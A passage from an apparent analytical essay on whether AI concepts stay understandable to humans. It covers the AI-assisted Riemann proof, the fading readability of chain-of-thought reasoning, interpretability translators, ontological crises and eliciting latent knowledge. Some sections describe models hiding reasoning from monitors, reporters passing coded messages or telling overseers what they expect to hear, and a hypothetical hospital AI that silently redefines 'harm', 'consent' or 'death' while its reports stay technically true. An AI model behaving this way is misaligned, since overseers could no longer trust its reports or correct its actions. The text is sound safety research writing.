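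This method had no obvious counterpart for the primes, because at a repeated zero a function's derivative is also zero, and whole numbers don't have derivatives. Claude suggested imitating the repetition with a long chain of *theta lifts*. A theta lift turns an automorphic form on one group into an automorphic form on another, and number theorists have used such lifts for decades. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain has about √X links, so for numbers up to a million it has about a thousand. Alpöge describes the ideas that led them to this chain as new, and he expected its length to astonish other mathematicians.

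Using a chain of lifts in place of a repeated zero counts as a new concept, because it makes a powerful method available where it wasn't before. But it stretches a familiar notion, much as the critics of Euler's formula stretched "polyhedron". A specialist can also state it in a sentence using terms already in the literature, though understanding why it works takes much longer.

Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* (2026), agrees that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. With Claude's help, he compared how widely five proofs written in Lean range over mathematics: the Riemann proof, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and three proofs by humans, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields and assigned each Lean file to a field based on its name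 and the names of its results. The Riemann proof was the broadest on both of his measures. Its steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 evenly used fields, and 29% of the links between steps joined two different fields.

Zador says that he is not a mathematician and that software produced the whole map automatically. He also sorted two of the five proofs more roughly than the rest. A bigger problem here is that the method had to assign every file to one of 35 existing fields. If Claude had invented a new field, the method would have divided it among the existing ones, and the proof would have looked unusually broad. The map is therefore some evidence that the proofs draw on many fields, but it can't rule out that Claude invented a new one.

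Breadth alone could be an obstacle. A proof that uses twelve fields may contain nothing that would surprise experts in each field, yet there may be no one who knows all twelve. Alpöge had prepared for this problem since he was a student by learning every tool he thought might be relevant, and he still found parts of the proof unfamiliar. A team of specialists could divide the work, but each member would have to trust the others about most of it.

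Some of the new concepts may come later. According to McBurnett, Alpöge thinks mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that real difficulty in a proof is a sign that the setup is wrong. If so, the clumsiness of the first proof shows where better definitions are needed, much as the faults in Cauchy's proof led to the idea of a simply connected face. Claude or another system may well propose those definitions, so the short version of the proof could contain unfamiliar concepts that the long one did not.

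### Tao's pipeline and "proof indigestion"

Three months before Alpöge's announcement, Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, had warned that a verified proof of a major result might soon exist that no human understood well enough to explain. He divides work on a problem into five stages:

1. somebody finds a proof;
2. people or programs verify it;
3. somebody writes an account that other people can read;
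4. the mathematical community digests and accepts the result, through refereeing and publication;
5. mathematicians give the result its natural form and "its right proof rather than its first proof", connect it to related results, and absorb it into the standard theory.

Tao calls the last stage *canonicalization* and thinks it is both the slowest and the most valuable. Paolo Ruffini's work on equations of degree five shows how much difference a better proof can make. In 1799 he nearly proved that no general formula solves them, but his argument took 500 pages and most mathematicians ignored it. Abel proved the same result in six pages in 1824.

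The stages used to be closely linked because people who found a proof generally had to understand it, and so could explain it. AI speeds up the first two stages far more than the others. Tao predicts "proof indigestion", in which proofs pile up unverified, verified but without a readable account, readable but not refereed, or published but not yet worked into the theory. The Riemann proof passed the second stage in a day and was partway through the third within two weeks.

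Better writing by AI would help, but Tao points out that a proof can be too polished. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. Tao learned how the analyst Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through Bourgain's papers. AI often writes hard and easy steps alike, or explains trivial points at length and the new idea only briefly. Alpöge gives an example from Claude's prose draft, in which Theorem 1 begins by observing that a number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½.

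Tao expects AI to help least with canonicalization, because that stage depends on a broad consensus among people. Claude helped to rewrite the Riemann proof rapidly and shorten it by a factor of more than fifty, which is evidence that AI can do part of the work. But a shorter proof isn't necessarily the right one, and nobody has had time to decide how the result should be taught.

Mathematicians also have little incentive to do this work. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) argues that proofs mattered largely as evidence of understanding, and that they are worse evidence now that machines can produce them without understanding. He proposes that universities give academic credit for a "motivated explanation" of a result, as they have long done for proving an open problem.

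### Is an unintelligible proof a proof?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026), De Toffoli and Duede argue that "proof" should mean more than a formally valid deduction. In their view, mathematicians need proofs to be intelligible and shareable, so that experts can understand, discuss and build on the ideas. They also argue that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word. A reader can in principle check an intelligible proof for herself, but nobody can check 17 million lines by reading them.

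The usual reply is that the theorem is still settled. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and the proof confirms all of them at once. None of those results requires anyone to know why the hypothesis is true. People can also run the checkers on their own computers, as dozens have done, so that they rely on software others can inspect rather than on Alpöge's word. De Toffoli and Duede themselves accept that mathematicians routinely trust one another about results outside their own fields. The classification of finite simple groups, written by many human authors, fills well over 10,000 pages, which would take five years of full-time work to read at an hour a page.

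The argument over the word "proof" resembles the one Lakatos's pupils have over "polyhedron". Requiring a proof to be intelligible excludes Alpöge's archive, just as Delta's extra clauses excluded the hollow cube, but accepting the archive stretches a concept that people formed when every proof had a human author. Both sides can accept the same facts, namely that the hypothesis is true and that people don't yet understand the proof. That is enough for someone who only wants to use the theorem, but not for someone who wants to know where else the method would work or where it would fail.

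People may not need to understand a method even to extend it, though. McBurnett reports that within ten days a company called Axiom had extended the proof to a broader version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems. If Axiom relied mainly on AI systems, as seems likely, then AI systems have arguably learned the concept before people have, by Schut and colleagues' test of whether a learner can use it on new problems.

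### Volume, breadth or a foreign ontology?

So far, the AI proofs seem hard to follow more because of their volume and breadth than because they use unfamiliar concepts. Tao explained the Jacobian counterexample with textbook algebra, and researchers were able to simplify the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days. The one idea that Alpöge singled out from the Riemann proof combines existing notions in a new way. Some of the archive's 17 million lines are also probably old results in a new format, because the archive is built on Mathlib alone and has to include proofs of any known mathematics it needs that Mathlib lacks.

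This conclusion is fairly firm for the first two results and tentative for the third. Williams wrote in late November that the proof's length, breadth and rough state made it impossible to say whether it contained ideas useful elsewhere. The rewritten versions were only days old at the end of that month, and people who haven't finished reading a proof can't rule out that it contains a strange concept.

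People posed all three questions in human terms and could recognise an answer because it was stated in those terms. A system that chose its own questions would have more opportunity to develop its own vocabulary. Written proofs also reveal little about the search that produced them. Claude suggested √X theta lifts, for example, but Alpöge's account does not explain why it chose that length.

On premise 1 of the drift argument, these cases are evidence that AI systems can go far beyond what people have proved while still writing mainly in human concepts. They are less reassuring about premise 2, which concerns the time and effort needed to follow a system. An official with a week to approve a plan can't do 23 years of reading, even if she knows every word. She might be able to rely on a 45-page outline if somebody had written one and she had reason to trust it.

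A better test will come as people finish shortening the Riemann proof. If the proof's length was the main problem, the remaining steps should become easier to explain as the routine material is removed. If specialists are instead left with a few steps they can verify but can't motivate, like Tao's choice of slice, that would be a sign of concepts they don't yet have.

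## Whether models' written reasoning stays readable

Before they answer, language models often produce text that works through the problem, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Overseers already depend on this text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. If the bed-planning system had written out why it chose its sixty measurements, that text would be the official's best chance of working out what slack-coupling is for.

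### Why the text is readable to begin with

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of mostly human writing, a stage called *pretraining*. It picks up both human words and human ways of setting out an argument. Developers then train it to reason at length, which Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes as unlocking an ability that pretrained models already have. Nobody had to design the reasoning to be readable, because models learned to reason from text that people wrote for one another. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this readability a "unique opportunity" for safety, since people can search the reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but they warned that it may not last.

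The later training is one reason for the warning. Developers typically give the model a problem with a known answer, let it make several attempts and check only the final answers. Training then makes the wording of the successful attempts more likely. If the attempts that say "forge" where a person would say "build" happen to succeed, the model starts to use "forge" more often, and nothing in the training reverses the change.

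Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, express this as a formula. If x is the problem, z the written reasoning and y the right answer, the model's chance of being right is

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over every possible z. The reward depends only on the total, so a bizarre z that leads to y is worth as much as a clear one. Sullivan and Koller prove that under such training a model can move arbitrarily far from human language without losing any reward. A model that learns by copying worked solutions can't, because it is penalised for departing from their wording. That limit is only as good as the solutions, though. A model that copies another model's reasoning could pick up its oddities too.

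### Language drift in small models

Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models on arithmetic word problems, each five times with rewards for right answers alone and five times on worked solutions. To measure readability, they cut each chain of thought short at various points and showed the part before the cut to three other models, without the original problem. They scored the text as more readable the more often those models guessed the answer the first model went on to give.

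| Model | Accuracy before training | After answer-only training | After copying solutions | Difference in readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

A negative number in the last column means answer-only training left the text harder to follow than copying did. This happened to Llama and Gemma, including when Sullivan and Koller compared versions of about equal accuracy. It didn't happen to Qwen, which could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when a model has to discover new behaviour. That seems plausible, but it depends on comparing one model with two others on a single set of problems. The test also can't distinguish odd wording from missing steps.

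Separately trained copies of Llama had more trouble following each other's reasoning after answer-only training than after copying, and so did copies of Gemma. Each copy's reasoning had apparently changed in a different way, so even closely related models may not always be able to read a model's reasoning.

In another theorem, Sullivan and Koller show that any cap on language drift also caps the reward a model can reach. This doesn't show that the most accurate models must become unreadable, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. The measure grows without limit as the model's chance of making the mistakes people make approaches zero, so a model that reasoned in perfect English and was never wrong would count as infinitely far from human language. They reply that if a model wrote the same faulty reasoning as people but followed it with right answers, the words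 must have changed their meaning. That is fair, but a model could also write a new and correct argument in plain English, which would count as drift and still be easy to read.

Some practical evidence suggests a trade-off between readability and accuracy. Sullivan and Koller recount that R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning, and that penalising this made the text more readable but the model less accurate. The trade-off may be avoidable, since Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used extra training to make degraded reasoning text more informative again.

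### Unreadable passages in large models

Larger models have produced much stranger text. When METR, an independent evaluator, examined OpenAI's GPT-5, it found a stretch of reasoning that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" among stray quotation marks, followed by "Now final code steps". A reader can tell that the model is about to write code, but not what it has decided or why.

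Much of the strange vocabulary is milder than this. Sullivan and Koller cite a translator that someone built for "Claudish", the users' name for the style of Anthropic's Claude models. It turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge". The original sentence clearly expresses an ordinary idea, and a newcomer could learn the dialect in an afternoon.

It is harder to establish how common the unreadable passages are. Sullivan and Koller report that Jose (2025) used an AI judge to look for meaningless text and found that leading reasoning models sometimes write unreadable passages within otherwise valid reasoning, and that Panfilov and colleagues found similar text in 2026. They don't give a rate for either study, and the passages people quote are presumably among the oddest. Outsiders also have trouble checking, because companies often publish only summaries of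 their models' reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) left GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash out of *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* for this reason.

Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 chains of thought from twelve open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. They gave two weaker models progressively longer opening sections of each one and recorded how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. The more accurate a model was, the less its reasoning tended to help (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve but ranked eleventh for helpfulness. There were exceptions, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, which was among the three most accurate and ranked first for helpfulness. The test shows how much of the work a model leaves out, but provides little evidence about whether it uses odd words. A strong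 model may write in good English and still skip steps it doesn't need, much as an expert's proof skips steps that a student would want.

### What the strange words might be doing

The strange passages may be compressed shorthand. Sullivan and Koller cite an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues prompted models to shorten text until people could no longer read it, but models could still use it with little loss. If so, somebody could write a dictionary for the passages or have a model expand them, and the ideas behind them might be familiar. But some of the odd language isn't compressed. The Claudish sentence about merging has seven words, and its translation has four.

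Another possibility is that the words have acquired private meanings. In 2018 Mordatch and Abbeel showed that simple agents rewarded for reaching shared goals could invent a code out of abstract symbols. Two years later, Lazaridou and colleagues trained language models to play games in which one describes something and another has to identify it, and the meanings of their words shifted. Those small systems were rewarded for communicating with each other, so the results show only that such shifts can happen. The newer experiment, in which copies of Llama drifted in different directions, also fits this explanation. One copy, working out the price of grooming a dog, treated the cost of the dog as the cost of the grooming. Sullivan and Koller interpret this as a change of meaning, but it could be a mistake. Even a word with a private meaning may not stand for a new concept, since "forging" might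 just be one model's word for building something.

The unreadable passages could also be useless habits, because training reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including words that contributed nothing. Jose's experiment counts against this, since performance fell considerably when he removed those passages. Sullivan and Koller take this as a sign that the model can still read the text.

But text can be useful without meaning anything. A model does a limited amount of computation for each word, so even filler lets it do more before answering. Deleting a passage may also disrupt the text after it. A better test would replace each strange passage with meaningless filler of the same length. If accuracy stayed the same, the passage had only provided extra computation. If accuracy fell, researchers could have another model paraphrase the passage. The paraphrase should preserve the benefit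 if the passage was shorthand, but lose it if the passage had a meaning that only the first model can interpret.

### Reasoning that nobody writes down

Even if a model writes in plain English, overseers can't read the steps it no longer writes down. To multiply 17 by 24, a weak model might need to write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 before adding them. A stronger one can go straight to 408, and the intermediate results exist only as numbers inside the network.

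AISI reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Phoenix (凤凰网科技), gives figures from the research. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a student who is good at competition mathematics an estimated 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier managed only problems that would take such a student an estimated six minutes.

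The same research found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It doesn't establish how often models leave content out without being told to. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

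OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes models' ability to reason without text largely to pretraining. It measures pretraining by *perplexity*, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and at one in five its perplexity would be 5. Models with lower perplexity are better at solving problems without writing. Some changes to a network's design also improve this ability. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and asks all the leading companies to publish their own figures.

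Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so the stage that teaches models human language also reduces their need to reason in it. This can happen without anyone intending it. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI acknowledges Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but denies that this was intentional. OpenAI's researchers call their measures imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning in normal use, and may do so accurately.

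### Translating internal activity into text

If models write less of their reasoning down, overseers can try to read their internal activity directly. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain completely how its models work, by breaking networks into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of his reasons is that as models do more reasoning without writing it down, people may catch fewer problems by reading what the models write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's internal activity.

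One such tool, which translates a model's internal activity into words, comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It works as follows:

1. The researchers record the list of numbers at one point inside a model as it processes some text.
2. One copy of the model turns the list into a description in words.
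3. A second copy, which receives only the description, tries to rebuild the list.
4. Training rewards the two copies for making the rebuilt list match the original.

The descriptions grew more informative over training in all three Claude models the researchers tried. In Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed such findings by other methods.

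It is less clear what the translator would do with a concept that, unlike being tested, has no English words for it. Suppose that a number inside the bed-planning system tracks slack-coupling. The first copy might describe the concept in familiar words, but a description short enough to read would probably lose most of the sixty measurements. It might instead write "spare capacity", which is accurate enough for the numbers to be roughly rebuilt but could mislead the official. Or it might leave the concept out, if doing so hardly affects the match.

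The two copies could also develop a code. Their training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions that people can understand, or even accurate ones. One copy describes and the other reconstructs, much as in the games where Lazaridou and colleagues saw words change their meaning. Like chains of thought, the descriptions start out readable because the copies come from a model that learned human language, and they could drift for the same reason chains of thought could. Rewording each description before the second copy reads it would be a partial safeguard. If the reconstruction then got much worse, some of the information was in the exact wording rather than in what the words mean to people.

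Anthropic's *Jacobian lens* reads a model's intermediate concepts as individual words or pieces of words from the model's vocabulary. The improved version in Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), published in *Circuits Updates*, also filters out readings that look spurious. This filtering makes sense when the reader is looking for familiar concepts, but an unfamiliar concept might well show up as a jumble of loosely related words, which a filter could remove as noise. Adding a new word for the concept to the vocabulary, as Hewitt and colleagues did with their neologisms, might help, but someone would first have to suspect that the concept was there.

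To test how well a translator conveys an invented concept, researchers could train a model to rely on a made-up quantity with a known formula. They could then check whether a person who reads the translator's descriptions can predict that quantity in new cases.

### Lost text and new concepts

Premise 2 of the drift argument is that nothing keeps AI systems' concepts understandable to humans without too great a sacrifice. Written reasoning has been a partial exception. While a model had to write its intermediate steps in a language learned from people, it usually had to express any idea that mattered over many steps in human words. The measurements by AISI and OpenAI are good evidence that this constraint is weakening, which makes premise 2 more plausible.

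These results don't show that models form new concepts when they reason without writing. AISI used competition problems, which students solve with ideas they already have, and a student who works out 17 × 24 in her head may be using the same method she would have written down. The unreadable passages don't show it either, since shorthand for familiar ideas could look just as strange. To show it, researchers would need to find something inside a model that affects its choices on new problems in ways people still can't predict after reading the best available translation. AlphaZero's later layers may contain such things. So far, the work on language models has documented only a loss of readable text.

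The lack of evidence for new concepts isn't very reassuring, however, because written reasoning is one of the first places anyone would look for them. If the bed-planning system produced its formula with no working, the official couldn't tell whether it had found a pattern no hospital manager had thought of or had run ordinary statistics without writing them down.

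## When the revised concepts are the ones our instructions use

A strange concept in the middle of the Riemann proof would do limited damage, because it couldn't change what the final statement means. But a revised concept can change how a system interprets its instructions. Suppose the health service tells its bed-planning system to cause no harm and to move no patient without consent. The system later revises its model of hospitals, and "harm" comes to mean something slightly different from what the service meant. The system's reports could then all be true by its own definitions while the plan did what the official had forbidden. She could miss this because she would read "harm" in its ordinary sense, and the word wouldn't look odd enough to ask about, as "slack-coupling" did.

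### Carrying a goal from one model to another

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) describes an *ontological crisis*, which begins when a system replaces the model of the world in which its goal was defined. He imagines a system that knows classical physics and has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which in its model depends on the movement of atoms. If the system switches to a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it can't tell which states of the new model meet the goal.

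One option is to define the goal in terms of sensor readings, which the system receives regardless of which model it uses. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the room's actual temperature, and a system might manipulate the thermometer.

He proposes to translate the goal instead. Let U be the goal, which scores every state of the old model, and let φ map each new state to an old one, or to several old ones with probabilities. The score of a new state s is then U(φ(s)), averaged if φ gives probabilities. To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that make the two models' predictions match. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating back should give nearly the same prediction as the original model gives. The models should also agree about what the system would see. His program adjusts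 both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

In a shortened version of his own example, a robot models a corridor as three squares: left, middle and right. The robot can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has four squares. Going by what it sees, it can match squares 1 and 4 to the old ends, and squares 2 and 3 to the old middle.

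| New square | Old square | Score if the goal was the right end | Score if the goal was the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Middle | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Middle | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Right | 1 | 0 |

The first goal is still clear in the new model. The second becomes ambiguous, because the new model has two squares where the old one had one, and the person who set the goal may care which of them the robot chooses. No map between the models makes them agree completely, because the end is one step right of the old middle but two steps right of square 2.

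De Blanc's program matched a model with four squares to one with five. In the best of ten runs, it matched the new central square about equally to each of the two old middle squares. If the goal had been to stand on one particular middle square, the new central square would have scored about half. If a ban on harm carried over in the same way, it would be hard to say what half-obeying it meant.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. The method also uses only what actions do and what sensors show, so it can't account for why anyone wanted the goal. If people sent the robot to the right end to guard a door, and the door turns out to be beside square 3, the translated goal still sends the robot to square 4.

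### A system told to make diamond

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a goal that seems much easier to define than harm. Programmers tell a system with unlimited computing power to make as much diamond as possible. The programmers know about atoms but not what atoms are made of. In the system's model, a carbon atom is a basic object with the label 6, so the amount of diamond is the number of 6s bound to exactly four other 6s.

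Experiments then reveal the atomic nucleus. The common-sense response is to redefine carbon as any atom whose nucleus has six protons. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and reports no known general formula for it. Suppose instead that the system could consider only worlds made of basic atoms. The simplest such world that fits the experiments contains a giant computer that simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the system's camera. The system would try to increase the amount of diamond outside that simulation, with unpredictable effects on the world people live in.

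Even the common-sense repair leaves a choice about what counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and a definition written before anyone knew of neutrons doesn't say whether to include it. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. If we redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, chimpanzees have some of them and lack others, so in choosing the definition we also decide how much to care about chimpanzees. Whoever translates the goal into new concepts is therefore making a moral decision, even if it feels like a technical clarification.

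The system could ask its programmers, but it would first have to identify them. If it defines a programmer in terms of basic atoms, it would face the same problem.

A commenter on the Arbital page objects that this problem comes from writing the definition by hand. The commenter argues that a system that learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same learning after its model of physics changed. This is a good objection to the diamond story, since developers don't train language models by counting labelled atoms. The question then becomes what a system has learned from its examples. According to the page, trouble is also likely well before any new physics, when a system finds a more efficient way to represent the diamonds it already knows about.

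### Why the official can't simply ask

If the system knows what its plan will do to patients, the official might hope to find out by asking it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why that could fail. They imagine an AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond. One part, the *predictor*, works out what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan. People choose plans by looking at the predicted video, but a complicated plan might leave a fake diamond on the pedestal or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't predict the video correctly. So the researchers add a *reporter*, a part that answers questions about what the predictor has worked out.

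Training could produce two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's model into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is in the vault or in a robber's bag. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

People can train the reporter only on cases they can judge. Both reporters answer correctly when the diamond is plainly safe and when a thief carries it off in full view. They differ only when a theft leaves no visible trace, and then nobody can supply the right answer for training. If people mislabel some cases, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

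Training might instead favour the translator because it is simpler. A translator needs only a kind of dictionary, but a simulator needs a model of how a person thinks. Christiano and colleagues reply that this advantage can disappear as the predictor's model grows larger and less like ours. Suppose simulating a person takes a million lines of code and translating takes 100,000. If the predictor's concepts change until translating takes two million lines, while simulating a person still takes one million, training would favour the simulator, which tells people what they expect to hear.

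This argument concerns the worst case, and nobody knows how often training would go this way. The researchers also consider only questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. A complete solution would still leave open whether a borderline outcome counts as harm.

### What later work has settled

According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a contest in early 2022 drew 197 proposals for training an honest reporter and awarded $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive the counterexamples the organisers had already listed. The organisers then described new ones. For example, one idea was to reward answers that a second AI system found useful, but the reporter could earn that reward by hiding coded messages to the second system in its answers to questions people can't check.

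Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove a more general result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). If a system is trained only on judgements of its behaviour, it may become a simulator of the judge, even if every judgement during training was correct. This can happen whenever there is some situation outside training in which the judge would be wrong. The theorem does not rule out methods that look inside a system. It assumes that people and the system describe the world with the same variables. Friedl and colleagues say that without this assumption it may be hard even to define an honest answer, since a question could be about something that has no counterpart in the system's model.

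Other researchers have used *unsupervised elicitation*, which tries to draw out what a model knows without giving it labelled answers. This can work well when the model already has the concept. But *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the researchers counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one. As they expected, the method did no better than guessing. Such methods might therefore recover a model's own notion of harm, but not the official's if hers is different.

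Unsupervised elicitation methods can also pick out the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether methods could judge the factual accuracy of political statements, and most sorted the statements by political leaning instead. The tests also included value judgements, which should get a middling score because they are neither plainly true nor plainly false. No method reliably handled all the paper's challenges. The tests used Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, so newer models may do better.

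*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under judges of varying quality, so that people can later request the answers an ideal judge would approve. But somebody still has to decide what the ideal judge thinks a moral term means. Researchers are also still building realistic tests. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues trained models to give poor answers whenever the overseer doesn't seem to know the right one, so that others can practise extracting what the models know (*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, 2026). The problem is much better defined than it was in 2021, but none of this work shows how to get honest answers from a system whose ontology differs from ours.

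### Lakatos's moves applied to "consent"

Even a system that translated accurately would meet cases that the words in its instructions never provided for. For example, a rule might allow a hospital to transfer any patient who consents. The system writes the requests and has learned which wording gets the most agreement. One patient agrees to a move she would have refused if the request had been plainer.

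Someone who wants to keep the rule has the same options as the defenders of Euler's formula. With monster-barring, they would declare that this was never consent and add a clause against persuasive wording. Exception-barring would limit the rule to requests that people write. Monster-adjustment would redescribe the wording as good communication, so nothing would need to change. Lemma-incorporation starts from the reason consent makes a transfer acceptable. If the reason is that the patient's own judgement of the facts should decide, the wording broke the link between her judgement and her answer. The revised rule would require that her answer be the same under any accurate wording.

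The system could also stretch the rule's concept of consent. If it became good at predicting patients' answers, it might count a predicted yes as consent and stop asking. If 99% of those predictions were right, about 50 of every 5,000 patients moved this way would have refused, and none of the 5,000 would have had a say.

People have to argue about which version of "consent" is right, because counting edges can't settle it. They can have that argument only if they know somebody has proposed a change.

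### How people redefined death

"Dead" is a moral and legal term that people have revised within living memory. *Brain death*, a clinical overview, explains that before the 1950s death meant that the heart and lungs had stopped, after which the brain stopped too. Ventilators could keep a body's blood supplied with oxygen after its brain had permanently stopped working, a case that had never arisen under the old concept.

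*Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) recounts how a Harvard committee under Henry Beecher proposed in 1968 that irreversible coma be treated as death. The committee's tests included the absence of reflexes and of unaided breathing. Its main reasons were practical: the burden on patients and families, and the cost of care. The change also made organ transplants easier. In May 1968, surgeons in Virginia had taken the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man with a severe brain injury, without his family's consent. The family sued, but the surgeons won in 1972 on the ground that Tucker was already dead. By then, Kansas had passed the first law to recognise brain death.

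People disagreed about how broadly to apply the concept. Paul Byrne and his co-authors held that nobody was dead by this standard unless the whole brain had been destroyed. The philosopher Robert Veatch thought that permanent loss of consciousness was enough, even if the body still breathed unaided. Elizabeth Linehan, another philosopher, replied that nobody could be certain that a partly working brain had no consciousness, and that treating a living person as a corpse is worse than the opposite mistake.

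The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1981 model law that is now law in 37 states, took a middle position. Under the act, a person is dead when either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem, have irreversibly stopped. The drafters deliberately did not explain how the two criteria fit together. Clinton thinks this omission helped the act win broad support but also caused much of the later confusion.

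One of the drafters' reasons has since turned out to be what Lakatos would have called a faulty lemma. They believed that the brain keeps the body working as a whole, so the body soon dies without it. *The Enigma of Brain Death* reports that this was wrong, and that biological life can continue for years after the diagnosis.

In 2021 a committee began to revise the act. It invited more than 100 people to take part, according to Scientific American. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) lists the questions the committee faced, such as whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent". In a joint letter, the Catholic organisations NCBC and USCCB (2023) quoted the old and proposed wording and objected that the change would replace whole brain death with partial brain death. The committee stopped work that autumn without reaching agreement. New Jersey lets people refuse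 a diagnosis of brain death on religious grounds, as *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* describes.

Suppose a hospital's AI system is instructed never to withdraw care from a living patient, and it silently adopts Veatch's definition because that definition predicts recovery better. It would keep reporting that it had never withdrawn care from a living patient, which would be true under its new definition. Families would not know there was a decision to challenge in court, and religious patients would not know they needed an exemption. Nobody would think to test the system's assumption about consciousness, even if it were false, because nobody would know that treatment depended on it.

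The human revision wasn't fully open either. The surgeons acted on the new concept before any state had made it law, but Tucker's family found out and made them defend what they had done.

### Definitions and tests that only work at home

A system could also get a word wrong without revising its meaning, if it never learned that meaning. Armstrong's *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* separates a definition from what he calls a *distinction*, a test that sorts things correctly only in familiar surroundings. Someone who had seen only small black dogs, and no other small black things, could identify dogs by checking for "small and black". Elsewhere, this test would accept small black rocks and reject white poodles. Someone who had learned from the same dogs what a dog is would make neither mistake.

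Plato is supposed to have defined humans as featherless bipeds. When Diogenes held up a plucked chicken, Plato added "with broad flat nails". He didn't wonder whether the chicken was human, so he must have known what a human was independently of his definition.

Armstrong thinks neural networks typically learn distinctions and then apply them where they no longer work. In the bed-planning system, "harm" might amount to "emergency transfer". That was a reasonable test over five past winters, but it would fail as soon as a hospital cut its transfers by turning patients away.

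He also points out that the result can depend on the order in which new cases arrive. Someone who knows only small black dogs and then meets wolves and Saint Bernards may decide that they are all dogs. Extended to the rest of the animal world, that category becomes a class of "dog-wolves". Someone who met every kind of animal at once would probably have left the wolves out. (One commenter finds this example unconvincing but the general point plausible.) An official who approved a series of small extensions of "harm" could therefore end up with a concept she would have rejected at the start.

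### Concepts with no exact successor

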